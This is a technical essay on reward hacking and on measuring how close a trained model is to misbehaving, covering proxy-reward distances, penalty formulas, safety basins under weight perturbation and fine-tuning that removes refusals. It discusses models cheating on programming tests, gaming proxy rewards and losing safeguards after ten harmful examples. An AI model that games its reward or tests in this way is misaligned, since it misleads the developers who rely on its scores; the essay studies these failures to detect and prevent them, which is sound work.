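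The true value always rises at first if the angle is below 90 degrees and the starting policy is in the interior of the region. It can start to fall when the path reaches the boundary and bends. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grids, trees and random tasks, using random pairs of rewards blended to different degrees. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This isn't an estimate for real proxies, because developers don't draw them at random.

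If we know an upper limit θ on the angle, we can stop training before the true value drops. We stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance in the space of visit counts falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the cleaning example, sin θ is 0.38. The proxy's gain is the steepest possible until the robot reaches the boundary and 0.20 times that afterward, so training stops at the boundary, where the true value is 2.44. The robot would get a true value of 3 if it spent all its time in the kitchen.

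In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. The rule also depends on a correct θ. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

### Distances between rewards

The angle between a proxy and the true reward is one way to measure how far apart they are. Comparing their values directly doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the values without changing which policies are better. A very small reward and its negative also have nearly the same values, even though they rank the policies in opposite orders.

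Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such irrelevant differences. One of them is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The agent receives a payment for entering a promising state and pays it back on leaving, so shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. EPIC first removes the shaping:

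C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, which also removes differences of scale:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that it limits regret, which is the true value lost by optimizing the wrong reward:

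regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) ÷ (1 − γ)

K measures how poorly the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies make, and is 1 at best. The limit on regret is loose even when K = 1. If all true rewards are 1 or −1 and γ is 0.95, regret can never exceed 40, but the formula gives a limit of 320 times the distance. The limit is therefore informative only if the distance is below 0.125, which requires a correlation above 0.97. If we sample all transitions equally, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 484 in the lava grid.

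Equal sampling may also include many transitions that are impossible in the real task. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where those rewards are inaccurate.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that take the task's transitions into account. A STARC distance also ignores how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. It is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. For any given task there are constants L and U such that:

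L × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × distance

Here the regret is a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies. The worst case covers every pair of policies in which the proxy ranks the second at least as high as the first. EPIC guarantees neither half of this inequality. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random tasks with 32 states, the regret of optimal policies had a correlation of 0.856 with a STARC distance and 0.778 with EPIC. When the experimenters kept EPIC's first step but measured size and distance differently, the correlation fell to 0.052.

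STARC's theoretical guarantee is also hard to use outside small tasks. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward that partly favored a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but nobody could have used them to set a safe threshold.

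All these distances require the true reward, or a good substitute. Gleave and colleagues suggest training one reward model on a large amount of human data and using it as the standard, or comparing several learned rewards with one another. Neither approach will detect a mistake that all the reward models share.

### Why an accurate reward model can still fail

Developers usually test a learned reward model on examples it hasn't seen. Skalse and colleagues point out in the STARC paper that this test only shows the model is accurate on that kind of data, while optimization moves the policy toward other data.

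For example, suppose a language model gives 1,000 replies equally often. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly, the best of which is worth 1, but gives a score of 2 to the remaining reply, which is worth 0. Its average error is only 0.002. A policy that maximizes the score always gives the worthless reply, so the regret is 1, the entire range of true rewards. Even without full optimization, drawing 1,000 replies and keeping the one with the highest score has a 63% chance of selecting the worthless one.

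The average error therefore limits regret only if we also limit how much more common training can make any reply. If training can make a reply at most ten times as common, the worthless reply can't exceed 1% of replies.

Marklund and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the reward model makes no errors on its own data. People often choose between two clips by what they expect to follow from them, but the standard method of learning a reward from choices assumes that they consider only the rewards within the clips. Because of this mismatch, with unlimited data on single steps, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. This reward predicts the choices perfectly, but it makes the worst policy optimal in the three-state task.

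### Abrupt drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic experimental study of these failures. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained policy networks on them, with parameter counts ranging over two to four orders of magnitude.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the drop abrupt? |
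|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health costs count too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
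| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled a few cars that had to merge onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway, but the cars on the ramp stayed stuck there. The proxy reward rose while the true reward fell sharply, and this drop was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

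The conclusions in the table are about network size, and other kinds of optimization can lead to different ones. When Pan and colleagues also trained a policy for longer on a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Reward hacking occurred even though most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tested whether they could identify bad policies by measuring how differently a policy acted from a trusted policy in the same situations. They tried three such distance measures. Guessing would score 50%. One measure scored 89% on one traffic task but 45% on the pandemic task, and each of the three scored below 60% on at least one task.

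Later experiments confirmed that the early trend can mislead. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two language models on programming problems in a setting that let them cheat. The models' attempts to cheat failed for about the first 10 steps, and honest solutions then took over until about step 25, when a more effective form of cheating took hold. A developer who stopped watching at step 20 would have concluded that the problem had gone away. This pattern appeared in all five repetitions for both models.

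### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackable is too strict to be useful. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behavior they have in mind. The paper therefore calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is a positive value r over the states and actions that some base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true value than the base policy.

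A high correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward doesn't by itself prevent bad behavior from being optimal. Suppose a model fails 50% of its tasks, solves 49.5% honestly and cheats on 0.5%. Failures earn 0 on both rewards, honest solutions earn 1 on both, and cheating earns 1.1 on the proxy but 0 on the true reward. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.99. Yet the policy that maximizes the proxy always cheats, which lowers the average true reward from 0.495 to 0.

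Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true value improves over the base policy:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both improvements are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from those of the base policy:

χ² = average of (new frequency ÷ base frequency) − 1

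χ² is the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times as common each behavior becomes, minus one. Always cheating makes a 0.5% behavior 200 times as common, so χ² is 199. The proxy improves by 1.20, but the term under the root is 2.18, so the lower limit on the improvement is negative and a loss is possible. Always solving the task honestly improves the proxy by 1.00 with a penalty of 0.16, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.85.

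The remedy is to maximize the proxy minus this penalty, which differs in two ways from the usual KL penalty in language-model training. First, the χ² divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a rare behavior becomes common. Second, the penalty compares the states that the policies reach, while the usual penalty compares only their actions. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions.

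Laidlaw and colleagues tested the remedy on three of the tasks from Pan and colleagues, although in the glucose task they made health the true reward and cost the proxy. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
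| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |

These results use the best penalty strength for each method. Finding that strength requires the true reward, so a developer without it would probably get worse results.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained policies against the worst true reward that fits the given correlation. This gives a tighter lower limit on the true improvement. If r is 0.8 and both the proxy improvement and χ² are 1, the earlier formula guarantees an improvement of 0.5 and the newer one guarantees 0.8. Their policies did better in the worst case in all five environments they tested.

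Neither guarantee covers actions that the base policy never takes. The correlation doesn't reflect those actions, so their true reward could be arbitrarily bad, as Liu and colleagues note. An extremely rare behavior is almost as hard to cover, because a developer who estimates the correlation from a sample may never see it.

### How a penalty trades rarity against reward

With the usual KL penalty, we can calculate exactly how the rarity of a behavior and the size of the reward error combine. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time and is honest otherwise, and cheating earns 0.1 more proxy reward than honesty. Training maximizes the reward minus b times the KL divergence from the starting model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the solution to this kind of problem, in which the probability of each action is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward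 ÷ b). For two actions, this means:

odds of cheating after training = starting odds × exp(extra reward ÷ b)

The starting odds are 1 to 99. At b = 0.02, the exponential is e⁵, or 148, so the odds become 148 to 99 and the model cheats 60% of the time. The table also shows a model that starts out cheating only once in a million replies:

| Penalty strength b | Cheating after training, from 1% | Cheating after training, from one in a million |
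|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.04 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.005 | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

The reward error is the same in every row, but whether it is harmless or disastrous depends on the penalty. Reducing b from 0.1 to 0.01 is enough to take the first model from almost always honest to almost always cheating.

We can also turn the formula around to find the smallest reward error that makes cheating more common than honesty:

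critical extra reward = b × ln(starting odds of honesty)

At b = 0.02, the model that cheats 1% of the time can tolerate a reward error of 0.092, and the one that cheats once in a million replies can tolerate 0.276. Cheating is 10,000 times rarer in the second model, but the tolerable error only triples because it grows with the logarithm of rarity.

The χ² divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence as cheating becomes rarer in the starting model. If a model cheats 1% of the time, moving to constant cheating gives a KL divergence of 4.6 and a χ² divergence of 99. If a model cheats one time in a million, the same change gives a KL divergence of 13.8 and a χ² divergence of about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues take the square root of the χ² divergence, but the penalty for constant cheating is still about 100 times larger for the second model than for the first.

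Penalties in the range of the table are common. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used 0.01 for training an image generator and 0.02 for image editing. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested 0.04 on a language model learning mathematics. It found that a stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy, which is one reason developers don't raise the penalty. We can't tell from these strengths how much cheating to expect, because the effect of b depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing b by ten.

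The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, and a real run may stop long before that. The starting rate may not even determine which model starts cheating first. *SimHack* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily make hacking take over sooner.

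## Perturbing a trained model's weights

The penalty formula uses the rate at which the starting model already cheats, which doesn't account for the slightly different models that training could produce. We can sample some of these models by making a small change to the weights and testing the behavior of the result. This is the full-scale version of changing one action of a policy and checking whether the policy is still good, and it requires neither a reward nor a training run.

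### The safety basin and its score

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* applies this idea to chat models that refuse harmful requests. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction, with one normally distributed number for each weight.
2. Scale the direction so that its length in each layer equals the length of that layer's weights. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.)
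3. Add α times this direction to the weights, moving α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps.
4. At each step, send the model 80 harmful requests and record the attack success rate, which is the percentage of replies that contain no refusal phrase.
5. Subtract each rate from 100 to get a safety margin, average the margins, and repeat for three directions.

At α = 0.1, each layer's weights move by 10% of their norm. The VISAGE score is the average margin, and a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model.

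Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all kept refusing within some distance of their original weights, but beyond that distance their refusals collapsed abruptly. The flat region is called the safety basin. LLaMA2's scores on exam questions changed more gradually, and its abstract algebra scores had a peak at α = 0.2. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion one.

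VISAGE measures the depth of the basin rather than its width, because the formula leaves out every step at which the attack success rate is 100%. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and another refuses everything up to α = 0.4, and both refuse nothing beyond that point. Both score 100, although the second model's basin extends four times as far. The paper describes the score as an average depth and suggests width as a separate measure.

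To test whether the score predicts safety after fine-tuning, the experimenters fine-tuned two models on harmful examples. LLaMA2 had scored 85.32. Vicuna, a chat model built on the same pretrained network, had scored 73.26. Ten examples raised the attack success rate to 90% for LLaMA2 and 95% for Vicuna. The model with the higher score was safer, but the difference was four requests out of 80. On a set of 520 requests, the rates were 85.2% for LLaMA2 and 89.2% for Vicuna.

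With only two models, a random guess would get the order right half the time. A simpler measurement, how often each model failed to refuse before any perturbation or fine-tuning, gives the same order. LLaMA2 failed to refuse 0.2% of the 520 requests and Vicuna 2.5%.

The score isn't very stable either. Vicuna scores 77.37 instead of 73.26 in another of the paper's tables, and the higher figure removes a third of its gap to LLaMA2. The system prompt can matter even more. An early version of Mistral, another of the tested models, scored 74.11 with its default prompt, 20.78 with none and 85.66 with LLaMA2's prompt. A role-play prompt that demanded absolute obedience slightly raised LLaMA2's score, to 86.56. VISAGE therefore measures a model together with its prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt would have to recompute the score.

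### What counts as a refusal

Searching for refusal phrases is quick, but it counts incoherent replies as compliance. The paper shows LLaMA2's replies to a request for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses, at five points along one random direction. At α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, the model produced strings of unrelated words, which count as successful attacks because they contain no refusal. At α = −0.25, it wrote fluent guidelines, but they began with finding out what the person you want to help needs. At α = 0.25, it refused.

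The detector can also make the opposite error and record a refusal when there was none. When the experimenters gave the chat prompt to the original LLaMA2 network, which had no safety training, it sometimes just repeated the prompt, and the prompt's wording set off the detector.

These mistakes make the exact position of the basin's edge uncertain, but they don't account for the basin itself. A second judge, a language model trained to recognize unsafe replies, produced a similar shape, and LLaMA2's text stayed fluent up to about α = 0.4.

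The flatness inside the basin comes partly from pass-or-fail scoring. Chen and colleagues found that the landscape of Qwen2.5-7B was smooth, with no flat floor, when they scored the probabilities it gave to text instead of whether its answers were right. Suppose a model always gives its most likely reply, and a perturbation raises the probability of complying with a harmful request from 1% to 40%. The model still refuses, so its safety score doesn't change. But reinforcement learning samples replies at random, so it would now produce compliant replies 40 times as often. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring doesn't explain all of the flatness. They perturbed the model nine times and asked each version for help with hacking a government database. All nine refused, in varied wording.

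The result also depends on who wrote the requests, because attackers can optimize a prompt to get past a particular model's safeguards. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* tested such prompts and found that some slightly perturbed models resisted them much better than the original. Only six of these prompts targeted LLaMA2, and four of them worked on the unperturbed model. The finding still makes sense because a prompt tuned to one set of weights may fail on others. Measuring the bad-neighbor share with such prompts could therefore make neighbors look safer than they would be against an attacker with access to their weights.

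### Why random steps miss the path of training

Training on ten examples destroyed the safeguards of models that had withstood large random changes to their weights. This is because the weights can change in so many directions. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. A random step of length 1 therefore moves the model only about 0.00001 along any direction chosen in advance, including the one that training will take.

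Suppose a model becomes unsafe after its weights move one unit in the direction training moves them. A random step would have to be about 100,000 units long to move the weights equally far in that direction, and a step that long might ruin the model in other ways. Testing more random directions hardly helps, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the training direction. Similar results from three random directions show only what a typical direction does.

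*Navigating the Safety Landscape* draws a straight line from the model's weights before fine-tuning to its weights afterward, and marks the model's position along it after each of five passes through the harmful data. Each pass moved the model farther from its starting point, until it left the safety basin. This explains how the safeguards failed, but it can't predict the failure because drawing the line requires the final weights.

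### A guarantee that covers very short distances

Chen and colleagues tried to turn the width of a basin into a guarantee for every possible direction, including the worst. They define a basin with Gaussian noise, which means adding an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every weight. A model has a σ-basin on a test if:

score of the original model − average score with noise ≤ τ

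Here τ is a small tolerance. Their guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, a technique for proving that small changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer. They apply it to weights instead of images:

average score with noise after training ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ℓ/σ)

In this formula, p is the average score with noise before training, and ℓ is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

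In their example, Qwen2.5-7B has a basin with σ = 0.003 and stays safe on at least 90% of requests under that noise. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the formula gives:

| Length of the update | Guaranteed share of safe replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.005 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

The noise is far longer than any of these updates. Its length is σ times the square root of the number of weights. With σ = 0.003 and 7.6 billion weights, that is 0.003 × 87,000, or about 260. The model withstands a typical random change of that length, but the guarantee is nearly useless for an update of length 0.01, which is 26,000 times shorter.

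The gap arises because the noise has a large total length but a standard deviation of only 0.003 in any single direction. The noisy versions of the old model and of the new one form two clouds of points, and the guarantee carries over what we know about the first cloud to the points they have in common. Along the direction of the update, each cloud is a bell curve, and shifting one by 0.01 leaves them overlapping by less than 10%. The score could then be high almost everywhere in the first cloud and low almost everywhere in the second.

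Real fine-tuning updates are much longer than those the guarantee covers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, produced an update of length 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate. Even for the shortest update Chen and colleagues list, 0.071, the guaranteed share of safe replies is essentially zero. They acknowledge that the guarantee is loose and does not cover common fine-tuning.

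They also argue that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, because all but one of the updates they list are shorter than the noise (the exception is 359). But length is a poor guide to safety here. The shortest update, 0.071, came from training on harmful requests, the kind of data that broke the model's safeguards within ten steps. It was about 1/3,700 as long as random changes that the same model survived.

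The guarantee also applies only to the fine-tuned model with noise added, so a developer relying on it would have to add noise to the released model's weights. The noise level is uncertain, because an appendix gives σ = 0.03 instead of 0.003. The larger value looks too high, since the model's coding score had already fallen to zero at 0.006. Even if it were correct, the formula would guarantee a majority of safe replies only for updates shorter than 0.038.

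### Some directions are much worse than others

A more practical approach is to choose the direction using the data a developer plans to train on. Chen and colleagues did this to study an experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give hostile and dangerous answers to unrelated questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues calculated the gradient on the insecure code, which is the direction in weight space that changes the model's fit to that code fastest. They did the same for a matching set of secure code, then moved the model's weights along each direction.

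The model's safety score fell much sooner in the insecure direction than in the secure one, while its general knowledge held up about equally well in both. A model that moves in the insecure direction can therefore become unsafe while remaining capable, which is more worrying than a model that loses its capabilities too.

This test has an advantage over both random steps and the line between old and new weights for predicting failures, because it uses the planned training data but needs only the model before training. However, a gradient gives only the initial direction, and a long run may turn away from it. For reinforcement learning, a developer could calculate the gradient of the proxy reward on the model's own replies, but Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples.

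In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two other directions in Llama-2-7B's weights. The first, the alignment direction, runs from the model without safety training to the safety-trained one. The second is the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful data moves the model. The model stayed safe after long steps in the first direction but only after short ones in the second, so they call the safe region a "narrow safety basin".

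Their method adds a penalty to fine-tuning:

total loss = task loss + λ × (length of the part of the update at right angles to the alignment direction)²

They fine-tuned the model on sets of 1,000 examples, 0% to 20% of which were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 21.5% of the model's replies to new malicious instructions were unsafe. The penalty reduced this to 4.1% without lowering accuracy on the intended task.

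The explanation is less convincing than the result. Yang and colleagues report that the harmful directions were almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, but random directions were nearly at right angles to it too, with a cosine of only 0.0085. If we treat the alignment direction as a single direction in weight space, the penalty applies to almost any movement, so much of the benefit might come from keeping the update short. However, a rival method that also limits how far the weights drift still left 14.5% of replies unsafe, which is some evidence against this.

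The penalty is also zero for movement either way along the alignment direction. Moving backward leads to the network without safety training, so an update could undo the safety training without incurring any penalty. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, LLaMA2 became unsafe along this line. A long basin in the alignment direction is therefore reassuring only if training moves the model forward.

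### Widening the basin

Developers may be able to make basins wider. Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter language model while adding fresh noise to its weights at every step. They calculated each update at the noisy weights but applied it to the original ones, which favors weights that still work when changed slightly. They compared this with several other training methods, including a form of dropout that multiplies activations by random factors.

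The table shows the loss on the model's original kind of text, where lower is better. The third column gives the loss after a random change to the weights, and the fourth gives the loss after fine-tuning on other text from the web.

| Training method | Original loss | After a random change | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 |
| Mild dropout | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 |
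| Noise added to the weights | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 |

Training with noise made the model much more robust to random changes and also reduced forgetting. Chen and colleagues conclude that resistance to noise directly limits the damage from later fine-tuning. The dropout model doesn't fit this conclusion. It withstood random changes better than the standard model but forgot more after fine-tuning, and the same happened with mathematics and code.

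The random change was also 100 times as long as the fine-tuning update, yet it did less damage in all three rows. Chen and colleagues expect harmless fine-tuning to do no more damage than random noise, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their figures contradict this if we compare steps of equal length.

These experiments measured how well a small model predicts text. They don't show whether a wider basin would preserve good behavior, and it could equally preserve bad behavior that a developer wants to train away. Larger models seem to have wider basins anyway. Chen and colleagues found that the basins of Qwen2.5-32B were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-parameter version.

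### Does rescaling the weights undo the comparison?

Dinh and colleagues' objection to measures of flatness applies here too. Rescaling a network's layers can change the effect of fixed-size noise without changing the network's behavior. Chen and colleagues use noise of the same size for every weight, so the width of their basins depends on the arbitrary scale of the layers. The length of an update also depends on this scale.

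The second step of the VISAGE procedure removes the problem for whole layers, because the noise added to a layer grows in proportion to its weights. But the problem remains if we rescale a single neuron. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and the incoming weights of each have a length of 1. The whole layer then has a length of √100 = 10, and at α = 0.1 each neuron receives noise with a length of about 0.1. If we now multiply one neuron's incoming weights by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes the same function, but the layer's length is about 100, so each neuron receives noise with a length of about 1. For the other 99 neurons, the noise is now as large as the weights, so a model that looked robust before the rescaling would look fragile after it.

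A neuron is unlikely to be rescaled this way by accident, but models trained with different methods may well distribute the size of their weights differently. Comparing basin widths between LLaMA2 and Vicuna therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing two directions in the same model, such as those of the secure and insecure code. Measuring distance by the change in outputs avoids this problem. Scherlis and Belrose do this when they estimate a behavior's total volume in weight space.

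### What other behaviors lie nearby

A safety basin shows how far we can go before refusals stop, but it doesn't show which other behaviors are within reach. Gan and Isola studied this question for useful skills. They define the solution density as the probability that Gaussian noise ε improves a model's score by at least a margin m:

density(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m]

Here θ is the model's weights, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with model size at several margins of improvement, including five percentage points.

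One test created 500 perturbed versions of each model and counted those that did at least as well as the original. On grade-school mathematics problems, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a number puzzle, it rose from 8% to 60%.

These shares count ties as well as improvements. The models also generated text partly at random, so a perturbation with no real effect would match or beat the original about half the time. A share of 64% therefore doesn't mean 64% of the neighbors are better at mathematics. Part of the trend arises because noise does less damage to larger models, as we would expect if they have wider basins. The results for the five-point margin are better evidence that real improvements become more common.

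Some of those improvements are superficial. Gan and Isola sampled 3,000 perturbed versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. The vote corrected a wrong answer by the original model on 12.3% of 1,319 mathematics problems. On another 19.0%, the original had found the right number but written it in a format that the automatic checker rejected. The density therefore includes changes in style as well as ability, and a test for misbehavior could have the same problem if it relied on the form of an answer.

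Their code also contained an error that gave all weight matrices of the same shape the same noise. In their comparison on Countdown, the vote's accuracy was 54.0% with the error and 55.6% with independent noise, so the error probably made little difference.

To find out where the nearby skills come from, Gan and Isola trained tiny networks to continue curves. They then perturbed each network 1,000 times and looked for versions that could continue a straight line. A network trained on many kinds of curves had good versions nearby. An untrained network had none, and one trained only on straight lines was already so good that perturbing it brought no improvement. The variety of the training data seems to determine which versions are nearby. If this also holds for behavior, a language model trained on many descriptions of deceit may have deceitful versions nearby, but nobody has tested this by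 the same method.

Refusals may be more stable than skills at this distance. When Chen and colleagues added the same amount of noise, 0.001 per weight, to Qwen2.5-7B, its safety score stayed perfect. This result covers a single random direction and plainly harmful requests, which safety training targets directly. It isn't evidence about subtler failures, such as cheating on a programming test.

### How wide a behavior's region is

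Gröger and colleagues trained constant shifts to models' activations, not their weights, and measured how far they could move a shift before it stopped producing the intended behavior. The shifts covered nine behaviors in 18 models. Some behaviors were traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate, and others were rules, such as repeating the last word of the input.

The two limits for keeping 90% of the gain, 34 degrees toward a random direction and 13 degrees toward another trait's shift, cover different sets of behaviors. For the four traits alone, the first limit is 31 degrees, which is fairer to compare with the 13-degree limit. Changing the strength of a shift mattered more than these angles might suggest. The median behavior kept 90% of its gain only between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained strength.

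A rotation of 31 degrees leaves 86% of the shift (the cosine of 31 degrees) pointing in its original direction. Gröger and colleagues found that this remaining part largely determines how much of the behavior survives. The part pointing in a random direction does little harm, which explains the width in random directions.

Rotating the shift 13 degrees toward another trait removes a tenth of the gain, even though 97% of the original shift remains and the new part pointing toward the other trait is only 22% as long as the original shift. Directions that correspond to some other behavior of the model have much more influence than random ones. If bad behaviors also have such directions, random perturbations will make a well-behaved model look farther from bad behavior than it is.

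Regions also grew during training. Gröger and colleagues mapped ten behaviors on a grid of shifts in six versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of training. The share of the grid that produced at least half of a behavior's peak effect rose from 0.13 partway through pretraining to 0.40 at its end, and to about 0.8 after instruction training. A width measured on a pretrained model may therefore be out of date by the time reinforcement learning begins.

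To connect width with random search, they perturbed the weights of each model 300 times at several noise levels and kept the 20 versions that showed a behavior most strongly. They then tested these on new questions and called a version an expert if it still showed an improvement. The search found no experts among the narrowest quarter of regions, and among the widest quarter it found at least one for 17% of model-behavior pairs. The correlation of 0.43 between a region's size and the share of experts covers only the 72 pairs from the eight models with at least one expert, and leaves out the ten models with none.

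Gröger and colleagues also predicted, before training, how well a model would learn to follow a rule. They invented six rules for sorting lists of made-up words into three groups and tested them on four models. For each rule, they checked how accurately a simple linear formula could read the correct group off the untrained model's activations. They then trained a shift to make the model follow the rule. Across the 24 combinations of rule and model, the formula's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained shift's accuracy.

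This is close to what a developer would want, but the test was easy. Three of the rules were clearly learnable and the other three were not, so the high correlation mostly reflects two well-separated groups. More flexible training could also learn more than a shift could. In two of the models, a shift learned almost nothing about a rule that depended on the number of vowels. Low-rank adaptation, which changes the weights themselves, reached an accuracy of up to 55%, compared with 33% for guessing. Training might therefore still produce a bad behavior even if the model's activations contain no sign of it.

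### What a direct test would score

Neither Gan and Isola nor Gröger and colleagues measured misaligned behavior. A direct test could keep their design but replace the task score with the rate of a specific bad behavior, such as editing the tests in a programming task instead of solving the problem. The solution density would then become the bad-neighbor share, the fraction of small weight changes that raise this rate above a chosen limit.

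We would score each perturbed model on at least its rate of bad behavior and its general ability. The behavior score would come from a judge that reads the whole reply instead of looking for key phrases. We need the ability score because a model that can no longer write a program isn't cheating when its program fails. We would count a perturbed model as bad only if its rate of bad behavior exceeds the limit and it remains capable. If 40 of 300 perturbed models exceed the limit but 36 of those produce nonsense, the share of capable, misbehaving models is 1.3% (4/300), not 13%.

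A harmless model can also exceed the limit by chance. If a model cheats on 2% of tasks, it will cheat at least five times in about 5% of 100-task tests. Among 300 unchanged copies, about 15 would appear to have a cheating rate of at least 5%. Retesting every flagged model on new tasks, as Gröger and colleagues did with their experts, would remove most of these false alarms.

Besides changing the weights at random, the test should move them along the gradient of the planned training and toward the weights of a version deliberately trained to misbehave. For each direction, it should record the shortest distance at which the model crosses the limit, both in weights and in KL divergence from the original. If none of 300 random changes produces a bad model, the bad-neighbor share is probably below 1%. The planned training could still be risky if a step along its gradient produced a bad model at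 a thousandth of the distance.

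## Measuring how little training produces bad behavior

The surest way to find out how much training it would take for a model to behave badly is to train a copy of it and see when the bad behavior appears. We choose the training data or reward, a behavior test, and a limit for the test result. We then train the copy in small increments, test it after each one, and record how much training it took to cross the limit. That amount is the model's training distance for that kind of training.

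A test run always changes the weights in the direction that training takes, which a random change could miss. But every measurement requires its own training run, and it gives advance warning only if that run is much smaller than the planned one.

### Four units for one distance

We can measure the distance in training examples, in updates to the weights, in the length of the weight change, or in KL divergence from the starting model. The units can disagree about which model is closer to bad behavior. Suppose two models cross the same limit after these invented amounts of training:

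| Unit | Model A | Model B | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | 400 | A |
| Updates | 50 | 25 | B |
| Length of the weight change | 0.5 | 0.8 | A |
| KL divergence | 0.9 | 0.4 | B |

Model B trained on twice as many examples as model A in half as many updates, because its batches had 16 examples and A's had 4. B's updates were longer, but they changed its outputs less.

The best unit for measuring the distance to bad behavior depends on what a developer wants to know. Someone worried about contaminated data needs the distance as a number of examples or a share of the data. Someone who limits KL divergence during reinforcement learning can measure the distance in KL divergence and compare it with that limit. The number of updates is comparable only between runs with the same batch size and learning rate. The length of the weight change is probably the least useful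 unit, since it depends on how the weights are scaled.

### Narrow data, broad misbehavior

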